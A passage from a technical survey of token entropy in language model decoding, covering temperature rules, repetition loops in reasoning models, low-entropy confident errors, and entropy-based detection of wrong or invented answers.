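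The generation experiments avoid this problem. Li and colleagues decoded greedily except when confidence fell in one chosen band, where they sampled from the full distribution. They then took the most common answer over repeated attempts. Sampling in the lowest band did not improve accuracy and produced few new answers. The largest gains came from sampling where confidence was between 0.3 and 0.6.

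They then tested a rule called Greedy-Threshold, which picks the most probable token whenever its probability is below 0.3 and otherwise samples as usual. The table compares it with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1.

| Model and measure | Unrestricted | Greedy-Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K, majority of 32 answers | 38.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K, majority of 32 answers | 73.1 | 75.5 |
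| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, majority of 32 answers | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2024, all answers | 48.7 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025, all answers | 56.1 | 59.9 |

The benefit disappeared for the largest of the three Qwen models but was substantial for gpt-oss-20b, the only model tested that writes long reasoning traces. The rule made answers slightly less varied. On AIME 2024, the number of different answers among 32 attempts fell from 15.1 to 13.3. The majority answer was right 92.6 percent of the time with or without the rule, so the rule mostly removed wrong answers that the vote would have rejected anyway.

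In these experiments, removing every token with a probability below 5 percent, at all positions, was more effective for the smallest Qwen model than caution at uncertain steps. It raised the majority score from 38.6 to 46.7. Much of the damage from unrestricted sampling thus seems to come from unlikely tokens, including those drawn where one token is clearly the most probable.

The two prescriptions apply to fewer of the same positions than their wording suggests. When the leading token has a probability below 0.3, the entropy is at least 1.31 nats, almost twice Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.672. When the leading probability is 0.6 or less, the entropy is at least 0.673 nats, so the whole band in which Li and colleagues found sampling most useful lies among the positions that Wang and colleagues call forks. Both sets of results support sampling there. The prescriptions conflict only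 at the most uncertain positions, where Greedy-Threshold removes all randomness and the two-temperature decoder adds some.

Both may well be right on average. Raising the temperature across the top fifth of positions could help more at the moderate forks than it hurts at the extreme ones. Running Qwen3-8B on the AIME questions with a decoder that samples freely between 0.3 and 0.6 and greedily below 0.3 would test this. Until then, other explanations remain possible because the models and benchmarks differ.

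*ReSET* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) nearly repeated the two-temperature experiment, but its results put more emphasis on low-entropy positions. It studied models compressed to four-bit numbers, which run faster but with small errors in their probabilities. The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output, AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and an entropy threshold of about 0.6 nats. Lowering the temperature at low-entropy positions gave consistent gains. At high-entropy positions, a moderate increase helped a little and further changes did not.

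Lowering the temperature at low-entropy positions helped by preventing slips. In one example, the compressed model still ranked the correct word "three" first, but gave "four" enough probability that the sampler sometimes drew it, and the error carried through to the answer. Compression probably makes such slips more frequent than they were in Qwen3-8B, where lowering the temperature at these positions had fewer errors to prevent. At uncertain positions, Lee and colleagues raised the temperature from the model's usual 0.6 to 1.0. Wang and colleagues started at 1.0, so the increases in the two studies cover different ranges.

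Lee and colleagues also found that any fixed threshold can misclassify tokens, because a token's entropy rises and falls with that of the surrounding reasoning step. In one trace, the step average was 0.3 nats at one point and 0.9 at another. In an uncertain step, even a digit determined by the calculation can cross the threshold, and a two-temperature decoder will then treat it as a fork and add randomness. When a step is more uncertain than the trace so far, their method compares each token's entropy with the average for that step. Combined with two-temperature decoding, this improved accuracy on a set of AIME problems by up to 2.6 points.

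Training can avoid much of this dilemma because an automatic check shows afterwards whether an exploratory choice led to a right answer, whereas a decoder's temperature has to be set before the outcome is known. *HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 80–20 split but treats high-entropy tokens differently depending on the outcome. On hard problems, it strengthens the updates for high-entropy tokens in correct responses and penalizes those in wrong responses more heavily than DAPO does. Yao, Li and colleagues report gains over DAPO of 8.6 points on AIME 2024 and 6.7 on AIME 2025.

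## Repetition loops at low temperature

Researchers disagree about how much randomness a decoder should use at uncertain steps, but removing all of it can cause a well-known failure in which the model starts to repeat itself and never stops. These loops are the clearest case of near-zero entropy accompanying a failure.

Repetition loops predate reasoning models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue 5,000 passages from web pages for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. Under greedy decoding, 73.66 percent of the continuations were repetitive, and their perplexity was 1.50. Human-written text was repetitive 0.28 percent of the time and had a perplexity of 12.38. Top-p sampling, which the paper introduced, came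 close to the human values on both measures.

The decoder Mirostat, covered in a later section, builds on this link between low perplexity and repetition, but low perplexity does not always come with repetition. Beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable one, had a perplexity of 1.48, about the same as greedy decoding, but produced repetitive text only 28.94 percent of the time.

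### Loop rates in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. Even runs at temperature 0 can differ slightly because of numerical noise. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

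All nine models looped at low temperature, and all looped less as the temperature rose. The table gives greedy loop rates for two families, along with rates under a looser definition. The first three models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The two OpenThinker3 models were trained on traces generated by QwQ-32B, the model in the last row.

| Model | 30-gram at least 20 times | 10-gram at least 10 times |
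|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

The looser definition flags far more responses as looping, and most of the additional ones are not loops. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only this definition had flagged and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

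The most informative result is the gap between OpenThinker3-1.5B, which loops 30 percent of the time, and its teacher, which loops 4 percent of the time. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so the gap suggests that the student failed to learn something. Pipis and colleagues consider such learning errors a key cause of looping.

How often a model loops also depends on the difficulty of the problem, which was measured by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the five hardest problems from each of the four exams, and in 13 percent of its responses to the five easiest. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems. They often solved the problem, began to present the answer, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce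 answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) report no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the table. They built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and ran open-weight models on it with a repetition penalty of 1.1. At temperature 0.6, loops of repeated sentences were less common in larger models, falling from 45 percent for the 7B distilled Qwen to 36 percent for the 32B, and from 10 percent for Qwen3-8B to 4 percent for Qwen3-32B. Loops of repeated digits showed no such trend, and in the Qwen3 family they became more common with size. The two studies' results may therefore be consistent for sentence loops, the kind that occurs in ordinary mathematical reasoning.

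The closed models Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, also looped in their thinking modes, on about 5 percent of the same problems and almost always on digits.

### How a loop can start in uncertainty

The possible next steps in a real trace are too varied to list, so Pipis and colleagues studied the causes of looping in a small artificial task on a graph. A start node leads to a root, and five paths branch from the root, one of which ends at the goal. The model reads a description of the graph and then writes a walk, one node per token. In the training walks, each move goes one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

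Jumping back is easy to learn, because the prompt specifies the start node. Choosing the right branch at the root is hard, because the model would have to trace each path through the shuffled description to find the one that leads to the goal. The model usually fails to learn this when the paths are long.

Their Proposition 3.1 gives the probabilities that such a model should learn. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct action. In every situation, the training data take the correct action with probability 1 − p and the same easy action with probability p. A learner that can't tell the situations apart has to use one distribution for all of them. Let q(0) be the probability it gives the easy action and q(i) the probability it gives hard action i. Training minimizes the average loss

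L = −p ln q(0) − ((1 − p)/n) Σ ln q(i)

with the probabilities adding up to 1. The minimum is at q(0) = p and q(i) = (1 − p)/n. The easy action keeps its full probability because it is available everywhere, while the hard actions have to share theirs.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy action gets probability 0.3 and each hard action gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore jumps back to the start, even though the training data favored progress by 0.7 to 0.3. There the model faces the same choice with much the same probabilities, so it jumps back again. With p = 0.3, three indistinguishable hard actions are enough to cause this loop.

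The entropy at the root, where the loop begins, is 1.74 nats, equivalent to about 5.7 equally likely choices. A model that had learned the task would have a lower entropy there of 0.61 nats, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The root's entropy is also far above the threshold of 0.672 that Wang and colleagues used for forking tokens.

Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion. A transformer with 85 million parameters behaved much as the proposition predicts. Under greedy decoding, it moved back and forth between the start and the root and reached the goal in 5.48 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Shorter paths made the right branch easier to learn and eliminated the loops, but the loops reappeared in smaller models. With short paths and greedy decoding, the full 12-layer model never returned to the start, while a 2-layer model returned about 10 times per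 walk and a 1-layer model about 53 times. This would explain why smaller models in the same family loop more on AIME.

The second mechanism needs no hard action. In another version of the task, the training walks choose among the five branches at random, follow the chosen path to its end, and start again if it was the wrong one. A perfectly trained model would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The actual model's probabilities are slightly off, and they tend to favor the same branch each time it returns to the root. Greedy decoding turns this slight preference into a fixed choice, so the model explores the same wrong path over and over. A chart of token entropy would show almost no sign of the problem. If the favored branch has a probability of 0.25 and the other four have 0.1875 each, the entropy is 1.60 nats, only slightly below the 1.61 of an even split.

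The greedy model visited its most-visited branch 11.84 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 44 percent of cases. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99 percent. Copying its own earlier choice can't fully explain the model's repetition, because the second most likely branch also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60 percent of the time, although greedy decoding never chose it.

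These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues retrained the models in the synthetic experiments because an error in handling padding tokens had affected the original training. Some details changed, but the main conclusions and the results for existing reasoning models did not.

Two greedy traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B resemble the two mechanisms. In the first, the model has to pair up twelve letters. It counts the pairings correctly, then endlessly restates that the letters of each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before its final loop and sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, used as a judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. In the second trace, the model repeatedly reaches a contradiction, restarts its analysis and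 makes the same mistake. Two traces are too few to establish how many real loops start in these ways.

### How repetition feeds on itself

Once a model has repeated a passage, another repetition becomes more likely. Holtzman and colleagues observed this in GPT-2 for nearly every phrase they tried. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by feeding sentences repeated up to 100 times to a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text. After a single repetition, more than 90 percent of the tokens were more probable than at their first occurrence. The probabilities kept rising with further repetition, then leveled off. They rose faster and higher for sentences that were initially more probable, which makes greedily decoded text especially prone to loops. The effect appeared even for sentences made of random words.

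Pipis and colleagues found the same build-up in their two OpenThinker3 traces. They plotted the probability of the most likely token at each of about 30,000 steps. When the final loop began, the probabilities still looked fairly normal. As the loop went on, their running average climbed towards 1, which implies that entropy fell towards zero.

The table below uses the numbers from Proposition 3.1 to show how this affects token entropy. It assumes that the probability of repeating grows while the five alternatives share the rest equally. The last column gives the average number of visits before sampling at temperature 1 would produce one of the alternatives, if the probability stayed fixed.

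| Probability of repeating | Each alternative | Entropy (nats) | Visits before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 1.74 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 1.09 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.0002 | 0.0095 | 1,000 |

Greedy decoding makes the same choice in every row, but only the last row would count as near-zero at a threshold of 0.01 nats. Someone who looked only at the near-zero share would notice the loop long after it began, and by then sampling would be much less likely to end it.

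Inside a repetition loop, the model's high confidence in the next token is justified in one sense, because the token it predicts does come next. But that confidence does not show whether the reasoning is sound.

The build-up depends on the training data. In the artificial task, the probability of jumping back stayed roughly constant through the loop when the training data contained no looping walks. When looping walks made up just 0.1 percent of the data, the probability rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Real models probably learn this pattern from repetitive documents in their training data. In a model that hasn't learned it, a greedy loop could continue indefinitely without its entropy approaching zero.

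A stronger model can also continue a loop that a weaker one started. Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the second OpenThinker3 trace, cut off after its final loop had begun. All five of QwQ-32B's greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop, although it rarely loops on its own. When given a shorter excerpt that ended at the first contradiction, it identified the mistake and solved the problem every time.

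Duan and colleagues describe a similar sequence in the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model and in Qwen3-8B. Just before a sentence loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" are especially frequent, and the model restates the same ideas in different words. Then it begins to repeat itself word for word, and entropy drops sharply towards zero. The word frequencies are based on a list of words that usually have high entropy, so they show more hesitation before a loop but don't directly measure the entropy there. The drop also looks more sudden than in the OpenThinker3 traces, perhaps because Duan and colleagues mark the start of the loop at the first verbatim repetition, when the model has already been repeating the same ideas for some time.

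### What a higher temperature repairs

Temperature directly affects the choice that starts a loop. If the easy action has probability 0.3 and each of the five hard ones has 0.14, a sampler picks the easy action 90 percent of the time at temperature 0.2, 42 percent at 0.6, and 30 percent at 1. Long runs of repetition become unlikely as temperature rises, so repeated text has less opportunity to reinforce itself.

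However, no temperature can make the correct action more likely than any of the four wrong branches, because all five have the same probability. Raising the temperature moves all six options towards one in six, so the model leaves the loop but then picks a branch at random.

In the artificial task, temperature 1 was not enough when the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches. The model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal within the token limit 72 percent of the time, while a perfect learner almost always would. When the only problem was a slight bias among equally good branches, temperature 1 was enough, and the walks were as long as the teacher's. The AIME results look more like the first case, because the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped at high temperatures but still produced much longer traces than QwQ-32B.

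*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) tests versions of Qwen3 with 2-bit weights, which introduce much larger errors than 4-bit weights. At temperature 0.6, the uncompressed 32B model solved 93.0 percent of the MATH-500 problems and the 8B model solved 92.4 percent. The table shows the compressed models' results with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

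| Model and temperature | Accuracy | Traces with loops | Traces reaching the limit | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, greedy | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| 32B, 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| 8B, greedy | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| 8B, 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

Sampling removed more than a third of the 32B model's loops, but the model's accuracy stayed 28 points below the uncompressed model's. Sampling barely helped the 8B model. These results fit the view that raising the temperature helps when the errors in the probabilities are small but can't make up for large ones.

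Much higher temperatures can reduce repetition but also lower accuracy. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, asked four models AIME 2024 questions, added the word "Wait" each time they finished, and let them continue. At temperature 0.7, DeepSeek-V3's response to the second "Wait" was identical to its response to the first in 86.7 percent of cases. At temperature 2, this fell to 3.3 percent, but the accuracy of its initial answers also fell, from 28.3 to 20 percent. The initial accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models fell from about 15 percent to nearly zero at temperature 1.99. A later section examines this kind of collapse in 29 models.

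The distilled 32B Qwen model changed little at temperature 1.99. Its accuracy fell from 77.8 to 73.4 percent, and 46.7 percent of its responses were still identical, down from 55.6. Wu ran the models through online services, so a truncation rule applied by the provider might explain the small change. Wu also counted repeated responses rather than loops inside a trace, and the DeepSeek-V3 figures at temperature 2 come from a single usable run. The results suggest that raising the temperature can reduce repetition but also make answers less accurate.

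Developers generally advise against greedy decoding for reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues note that most recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, citing the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) gives the usual recommendations as between 0.6 and 1, with 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and 1 for gpt-oss-20b. Some closed models don't let users set the temperature.

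Some companies still decode greedily because they want reproducible output. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system for explaining financial software in which loops affected 75 to 80 percent of runs. Processing that normally took 28 minutes took between 40 and 160. A presence penalty of 1.2, which subtracts 1.2 from the logit of every token that has already appeared, fixed one of three kinds of loop.

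Such a penalty often fails, probably because it is too small to overcome the looping token's lead. Subtracting 1.2 from a token's logit divides its odds against an unused token by about 3.3, so a looping token that leads by 999 to 1 still leads by about 300 to 1. The penalty has to work early, before repetition makes the token even more likely. It also makes legitimate reuse of names and symbols less likely.

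### How to tell a loop from routine text

Since about half the tokens in a normal trace can have near-zero entropy, the length of a near-zero run is a better sign of a loop than the overall share of near-zero tokens. If half the tokens were near-zero and fell at random, the longest run in a 20,000-token trace would typically be about 14 tokens. Real runs are longer because near-zero tokens cluster, so the cut-off for run length, like the usual near-zero share, has to come from comparable normal traces. Allowing an occasional exception within a run also helps, because one uncertain token per cycle would otherwise split a loop into short runs.

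A run of several hundred tokens with near-zero entropy could be a loop or a long copied table. Counting repeated n-grams distinguishes them, because copying a table once repeats each sequence once, whereas a loop repeats the same sequence many times. The count also reveals loops whose entropy has not yet fallen. A solution that keeps using one formula will also contain repeated n-grams, but the text between them will usually include some tokens with higher entropy. Low entropy and repeated n-grams together are therefore stronger evidence of a loop than either alone.

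Alimaskina and colleagues detect loops during generation using n-grams alone, by checking whether any 20-gram occurs at least four times in the last 1,024 tokens. If the model gave an answer before the loop, their program stops and returns that answer. Otherwise, it starts again with the uncompressed model. This raised the compressed 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2 to 74.2 percent, mostly because the uncompressed model took over often.

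For the 32B model, accuracy was 65 percent without a detector, 73 percent with the n-gram detector, and 69 percent with a detector that watches for signs of uncertainty, such as hesitation words or high-entropy steps. The difference between the two detectors is about 20 problems in a single run, so it is not conclusive, but it is consistent with uncertainty being highest before a loop and disappearing once the loop is established. The comparison did not include a detector based on long runs of near-zero entropy.

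The n-gram rule requires four occurrences within 1,024 tokens, so it misses any cycle longer than about 330 tokens. It also misses loops in which the model keeps making the same argument in new words. To catch those cases, Duan and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal activations and raised an alarm when its score stayed high over several sentences. Across eight models, it warned of 64 to 76 percent of sentence loops before the verbatim repetition began, usually by more than a thousand tokens. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal traces, too many for a program that stops generation at the first warning.

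Detecting loops in numbers requires a separate rule, because correct long division can repeat the same digits with near-zero entropy. Duan and colleagues therefore never asked for more than 500 digits and counted repeated digits as a loop only when the repetition ran past that length.

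## Wrong answers given with low entropy

Readers can recognize a loop by its repeated text even before its entropy falls. A fluent wrong answer with near-zero entropy has no such outward sign, because its text doesn't repeat and each sentence seems to follow from the last.

### A proof for copied strings

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors of this kind are unavoidable in one simple task, where a model receives a string of zeros and ones, followed by a stop symbol, and has to write the same string again. The result assumes greedy decoding and a decoder-only transformer, the usual design of a language model. The position embeddings, which encode where each token stands, must also meet a technical condition called compactness, as most kinds in common use do.

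Suppose the model can correctly copy the first N bits of some infinite bit string, for any N, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. The theorem then implies that, for every large enough N, there is another N-bit string that the model copies wrongly. This string's log-perplexity (mean surprisal) is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ), which is also the upper bound for the string copied correctly. If γ is zero, the log-perplexity of the failed strings approaches zero as they get longer.

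The proof rests on an earlier continuity theorem. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, the model's next-token probabilities are almost the same for both. Flipping one bit in a long string of length N that the model copies correctly changes only 1/N of the input. For large N the probabilities therefore barely change, and greedy decoding writes the original string again, which is wrong at the flipped bit. The correct bit has a high surprisal, but the proof assumes that no probability falls to zero, so the surprisal is finite and averaging divides it by N.

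The table shows the effect of the averaging when the model gives a probability of 0.999 to the bit it predicts at every position, and therefore 0.001 to the correct bit at the flipped position.

| Length in bits | Perplexity, string copied correctly | Perplexity, string with one flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.001 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.001 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.008 |
| 10,000 | 1.001 | 1.002 |

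These perplexities are for the string the model should have written. Researchers studying reasoning traces usually score the text the model did write, which hides the error. At the flipped position, the model gives the wrong bit a probability of 0.999, so the entropy is 0.008 nats, the same as everywhere else. Neither the maximum entropy nor the entropy over any window or run would locate the mistake.

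Sampling doesn't necessarily help. Veličković and colleagues show that the chance that the model writes anything other than the original string is at most N(γ + ε), where ε is the small change in probability that the flip causes. With N = 100 bits and γ + ε = 0.0001, at least 99 percent of samples would contain the same wrong string, so the answer entropy would be close to zero too.

They tested the prediction on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model. One string was all zeros and the other ended in a single 1. As the strings grew, each model's predictions for the two strings became more alike, the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed, and the two log-perplexities converged. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the line too early.

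### From copying to reasoning

The theorem proves that such strings exist, but not how common they are or how long they must be. Few reasoning problems depend on one symbol in a very long input. The closest equivalent is probably a long list of data in which one entry breaks a regular pattern, but the model continues the pattern.

A trace's perplexity can't reveal a single wrong step, even one to which the model assigned a low probability, because perplexity depends on the mean surprisal of all the tokens. In a trace of 20,000 tokens, one token with a surprisal of 6.9 nats raises the mean by about 0.0003 nats.

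The same dilution affects training. Veličković and colleagues derive that the gradient from the failed string shrinks to zero as the string grows, so training hardly corrects the error. They assume in the proof that the predictions become correct at every position, which can't be true at the flipped bit. The conclusion still holds because the loss also averages over all N positions.

Perplexity can also mislead when someone uses it to choose between models. Consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with confidence 1 − γ, and is right in a share a of cases. Its log-perplexity on the correct answers is

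L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

A model that is right 70 percent of the time with confidence 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.632 on the correct answers. A model that is right 80 percent of the time with confidence 0.95 has one of 0.640, so choosing the lower value selects the less accurate model. If log-perplexity is computed on the models' own answers instead, the values are 0.51 and 0.05, which depend only on confidence.

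To see whether this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and compared versions saved every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, lower log-perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities and one of the lowest entropies. Falling entropy was thus a sign of learning on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones it also made the remaining errors more confident.

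### How often wrong answers are confident

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, measured confident errors in models trained on school arithmetic. They looked only at computed numbers, meaning numbers in the trace that don't appear in the problem. They defined confidence as exp(−H_max), where H_max is the highest entropy among these numbers. A confidence above 0.5 means the entropy was below 0.69 nats at every computed number.

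They trained the same base models in two ways. In the standard way, the model imitated full worked solutions and then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. In their alternative, the model first imitated solution plans without numbers. Reinforcement learning then added α·exp(−H_max) to the reward for a correct answer and subtracted β·exp(−H_max) for a wrong one, where α and β set the strength of the two terms. The table gives the share of wrong answers, and separately the share of right answers, with confidence above 0.5.

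| Model | Training | Confident share of wrong answers | Confident share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 24.43% | 20.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confidence reward | 15.34% | 32.11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 12.33% | 13.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Confidence reward | 10.37% | 16.72% |

After standard training, confidence was nearly useless as a sign of correctness, and Llama's wrong answers were confident slightly more often than its right ones. The share of confident answers that are wrong is more useful to someone using the model, but it also depends on accuracy. On GSM8K, the two Llama versions solved 86.3 and 86.7 percent of the problems. If the rates in the table apply there, about 16 percent of the confident answers were wrong after standard training and about 7 percent after the alternative.

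We can't attribute the fall from 24.43 to 15.34 percent to the confidence reward alone, because the two versions were also trained to imitate different material. The limit of 0.69 nats is also a loose one for confidence. It is slightly above the 0.672 nats that Wang and colleagues used to mark forking tokens, so some of these "confident" errors contain a number for which the model had two almost equally likely options. Wang and Zhang also report fewer confident errors at a confidence threshold of 0.9, which requires an entropy below 0.105 nats.

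Reinforcement learning can make wrong solutions more probable. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared each wrong solution's probability with its probability under the original model. As training went on, a substantial fraction of the wrong solutions became significantly more probable. GRPO penalizes all wrong answers to a question equally, so the paper proposes a larger penalty for those that have gained probability.

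Models sometimes answer confidently and wrongly even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. In *HACK* (2025), between 9 and 43 percent of such errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples with high answer probability and low semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, so asking the same model again in these cases would often produce the same error. Both papers also find correct answers with low certainty, so a strict entropy filter would discard some correct answers and keep some wrong ones.

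### What a second model can reveal

Token entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, so it is the same whether the favored token is right or wrong. A second model may not make the same mistake. If it gives the wrong token a probability of 0.05, the token's surprisal under that model is 3.0 nats.

The average surprisal under the second model includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two distributions. A confident error can show up in this term, which the first model's own entropy leaves out.

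Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared two ways to detect wrong answers, using seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. One model answered greedily, and a second read the answer in a single forward pass. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's perplexity detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.727, against 0.595 for the first model's entropy. The gap was widest when Qwen2.5-7B read OLMo-3-7B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.896 for Qwen's perplexity and 0.503, about chance, for OLMo's entropy.

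The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, the paper's only benchmark with written-out reasoning, where the two AUROCs were 0.623 and 0.584. Having the second model solve the problem and comparing the final answers gave 0.898 but took more compute. Much of that success must come from the second model's own ability, since that model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 90 percent of the problems. For mathematical reasoning, comparing independent solutions seems to detect wrong answers far better than having a second model assess the first model's wording.

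Two models can also share a gap in their knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.42 for detecting wrong answers, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847. Models of similar size from different families often detected each other's errors well on MMLU, but a stronger second model helped more on the trivia questions.

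### Confident tokens that a teacher rejects

Cui (2025) made the same comparison token by token in a post titled *Beyond the Fork*, using Qwen2.5-3B as the student and Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, as the teacher. Across more than 300,000 tokens from the hardest problems in MATH-500, Cui found a dense cluster where the student's entropy was near zero and the teacher's predictions differed strongly from the student's. These tokens, which Cui calls silent errors, were more common in responses with wrong answers.

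Many of these tokens may not be errors. Cui ranked tokens by KL divergence divided by the student's entropy, and the top two were formatting tokens, such as the bracket that opens a displayed formula. A teacher that formats differently will reject such a token even though it can't affect the answer. Dividing by entropy also raises the rank of the tokens the student is most certain of, even when they are harmless. Words such as "To" and "First" ranked high as well. Cui reads them as premature commitments to an approach, but doesn't test whether replacing them would change the answer. Cui also gives no overall rate.

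In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied distillation in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities at each token. Across three pairs of models, 3 to 15 percent of all tokens had low student entropy and high disagreement with the teacher, while 40 to 47 percent had low entropy and little disagreement. Roughly 6 to 27 percent of the student's confident tokens therefore showed high disagreement with the teacher.

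Three worked examples show how far a disputed token can be from an actual mistake:

- With an entropy of 0.02 nats, the student writes the general variable k where the teacher prefers the number 2. The teacher still gives k a probability of 30 percent, and nothing is wrong with the student's sentence.
- The student adds 16 + 72 + 72 + 36 + 4 and writes 190. At the final 0 its entropy is 0.40 nats, and the teacher prefers a 6. But the correct sum is 200, so the teacher's digit is wrong too, and the student's mistake came earlier in the number.
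- The student writes cot B as sin B / cos B, which is upside down. The disputed token is the first B, with an entropy of 0.12 nats, although the wrong token is the "sin" before it.

Disagreement is thus a reason to inspect a passage, and not a label for the token that caused the error.

These tokens are still useful for training. Xu, Sang and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B student on only the 10 percent of tokens that best combined low entropy with disagreement, and it scored 76.1 percent on MATH-500. Training on all tokens gave 76.7 percent, and choosing 10 percent by disagreement alone gave 74.3 percent. Training on the half of the tokens that ranked lowest on entropy and disagreement together gave 72.3 percent, so the four scores span only 4.4 points.

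This seems to conflict with *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, which proves that, on average, the information a token carries about the final reward can't exceed the token's entropy. In its experiments on correct responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy ones to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different sources of information. If a model writes the same wrong token in nearly every attempt, comparing its attempts can't show that the token caused the error, because almost no attempts lack it. A teacher supplies the alternative that the model almost never writes. Confident errors are therefore hard to find with entropy and hard to remove by rewarding final answers.

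### Inventions, refusals and citations

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, about things such as invented people, future events and papers that don't exist. The questions were short and factual, so the results may not apply to long traces.

Token entropy separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.757. When Mason and Anand used it to choose 30 percent of the responses for checking, and replaced any invented answers they found with refusals, accuracy rose from 75.8 to 90.2 percent. Choosing by response length gave 87.6 percent. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, because they claimed more confidence when they were wrong.

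Mason and Anand argue that entropy is harder to fake than text because standard training can't produce low entropy on wrong tokens. Their list of failures contradicts this, since it includes fluent fabrications with low entropy. It is unclear how common these are. The method treats high entropy as suspicious, which works only if fabrications usually have higher entropy. One of the paper's figures shows this pattern, but the caption of another describes fabricated responses as having lower entropy.

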